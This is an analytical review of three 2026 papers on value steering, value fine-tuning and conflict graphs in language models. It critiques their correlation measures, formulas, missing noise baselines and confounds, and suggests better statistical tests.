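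Some researchers measure whether values shift together instead of how far each one shifts. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) had a language model write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 narrow values, the model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for 29,568 actions in total. Four models rated the actions before and after being steered, mostly by prompts containing two, four or eight example decisions. Chen and Shen combined the ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten values and calculated how strongly the shifts in each pair of scores correlated.

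They use "coordination hubs" for values whose shifts often correlate strongly with those of the others, and name Conformity, Tradition and Security as frequent examples. According to the caption of their first figure, an edge's direction denotes influence. But the correlation between two values' shifts, such as those in Security and Conformity, is the same in either order, so their table of correlations cannot show which value influences the other.

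The main results for the overall measure, which is meant to capture how strongly all the values shift together, also don't fit its printed formula. The formula squares all the correlations in the 10 × 10 table, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by √10. Each value's shifts correlate perfectly with themselves, so the diagonal alone contributes ten ones, and the result must be at least √10/√10 = 1, but the main results range from 0.09 to 0.15.

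Chen and Shen leave the diagonal out of their heatmaps, so they probably left it out of the calculation too. In that case, the printed formula gives three times the typical correlation between two values, and a result of 0.12 means a typical correlation of 0.04. If they instead averaged the 90 squared correlations before taking the square root, the typical correlation is 0.12.

Correlations this weak could be noise. When shifts are unrelated, their measured correlation across n samples is typically about 1/√(n − 1) in size. The paper doesn't make clear what counts as a sample, but if each of the roughly 80 test scenes is one, the typical chance correlation is 0.11. Under the second reading of the formula, the average results are 0.11 for DeepSeek and Qwen, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.135 for GPT-4o-mini, so only GPT-4o-mini's is clearly higher than chance. Under the first reading, chance would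 produce the reported figures if there were about 600 samples.

The appendices contain several checks but no noise baseline. In one check, the researchers repeatedly drew 80% of the scenes and found that the overall measure varied by only 0.01 to 0.02. This shows that a few unusual scenes aren't responsible for the result, but noise could be just as stable, because the measure combines 45 correlations. If all of them were random, the measure would still vary by only about 0.01 from one experiment to another. A better check would be to repeatedly shuffle each value's shifts among the scenes and recalculate the measure.

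The same hubs appear under different steering targets, but noise could still explain this if the researchers measured all of a model's shifts from the same unsteered answers. Errors in those answers would then affect every result. For example, Conformity and Tradition might both score too high in the same scenes by luck. Both scores would then tend to fall in those scenes after steering, whatever the target, so their shifts would correlate each time.

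Chen and Shen also found that ratings for hub values tended to become more extreme after steering, which they interpret as a sign of risk. The pattern may also reflect how readily each value changes, because values that move further have more signal relative to noise, so their shifts can correlate more strongly.

Their data could support a test of direction. They define a second measure, the average shift in one value divided by the gain in the target, which can differ between steering Security and steering Power. They steered six of the ten values, so they could compare 15 pairs in both directions. But some targets barely moved. One of DeepSeek's gains for Security was only 0.02, and dividing by such a small number would greatly inflate any side effect. The prompts may also have acted directly on several values.

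### Training a model towards one value

Fine-tuning has side effects that look much like those of steering. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, fine-tuned eight open models towards each of 15 values, including empathy, creativity and deception. They trained the models to prefer the answer that expressed the value over one that didn't. The models then answered 6,360 prompts about political issues, and another language model listed the values in each answer.

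Models trained towards creativity often expressed innovation, and models trained towards empathy often expressed understanding. Training towards either justice or fairness made the other the second most common value. We would expect this symmetry from two similar values. The language model that listed the values may also use both words for the same passage, and training examples about justice are often about fairness as well.

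Other patterns reflect how common a value is. In the base models, empathy was among the five most common values after training towards 12 of the other 14 values, including violence. In the models that already had post-training, respect made the top five for 12 of the 15 values and understanding for 11. An analyst who drew an arrow from each trained value to the other values in its top five would draw one from creativity to empathy but none back, because empathy is so common. The lists rank values by how often they appear, so a value can make the top five without having become more common. Comparing each model with its version from before this training would show whether the value had become more common.

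These results also come from models prompted to express the value. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, training alone raised the average frequency of the target value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the prompt alone raised it to 42.9%. The prompt therefore probably caused most of the side effects in that model.

It is harder to explain by similarity why training towards creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests more than training towards violence or deception did. Creativity could have a real causal effect on caution, or the difference could come from the amount of training, since there were 30,779 training pairs for creativity and only 637 for violence. Training on the same number of pairs for each value would show which explanation is right.

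### A graph of conflicts

A graph of values can also represent conflicts rather than causes. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) draws an edge between two values if they can conflict in a request. For example, when a user asks how to knock down a wasp nest without professional help, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. The paper gives each of ten values a number, called its loading, on an axis in the model's activations. The difference between two loadings, multiplied by the position of the current activations on that axis, predicts which value the answer will favour.

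Unlike similarity, this prediction has a direction, because swapping the two values reverses its sign. But the direction shows only which value the model puts first when the two conflict. A model can put privacy before autonomy even if making it care more about privacy wouldn't change how much it cares about autonomy.

Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B on eight pairs of conflicting values. They scored each answer from −100 to 100 according to which value it favoured. Switching from negative to positive steering shifted the scores by an average of 42.8 points when the directions were calculated without data on the pair being tested, compared with 3.2 points for random directions. So the loadings contain information about trade-offs that the researchers had not used to fit them.

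Directions fitted to one pair also affected most of the others. In 86% of 90 comparisons, using another pair's direction shifted the score by more than 10 points. We would expect this if many conflicts depend on one contrast, roughly between doing what the user wants and protecting people from harm. Such a contrast would be a shared cause rather than a causal link between values.

The score is one value's rating minus the other's, so a 40-point shift could mean that privacy rose by 40, that autonomy fell by 40, or that privacy rose by 20 and autonomy fell by 20. Che and Wu could check which value changed because their judge rated each one separately. They acknowledge that finding the mechanism the model uses will require further causal tests, including ones that separate the trade-off from changes in answer quality.
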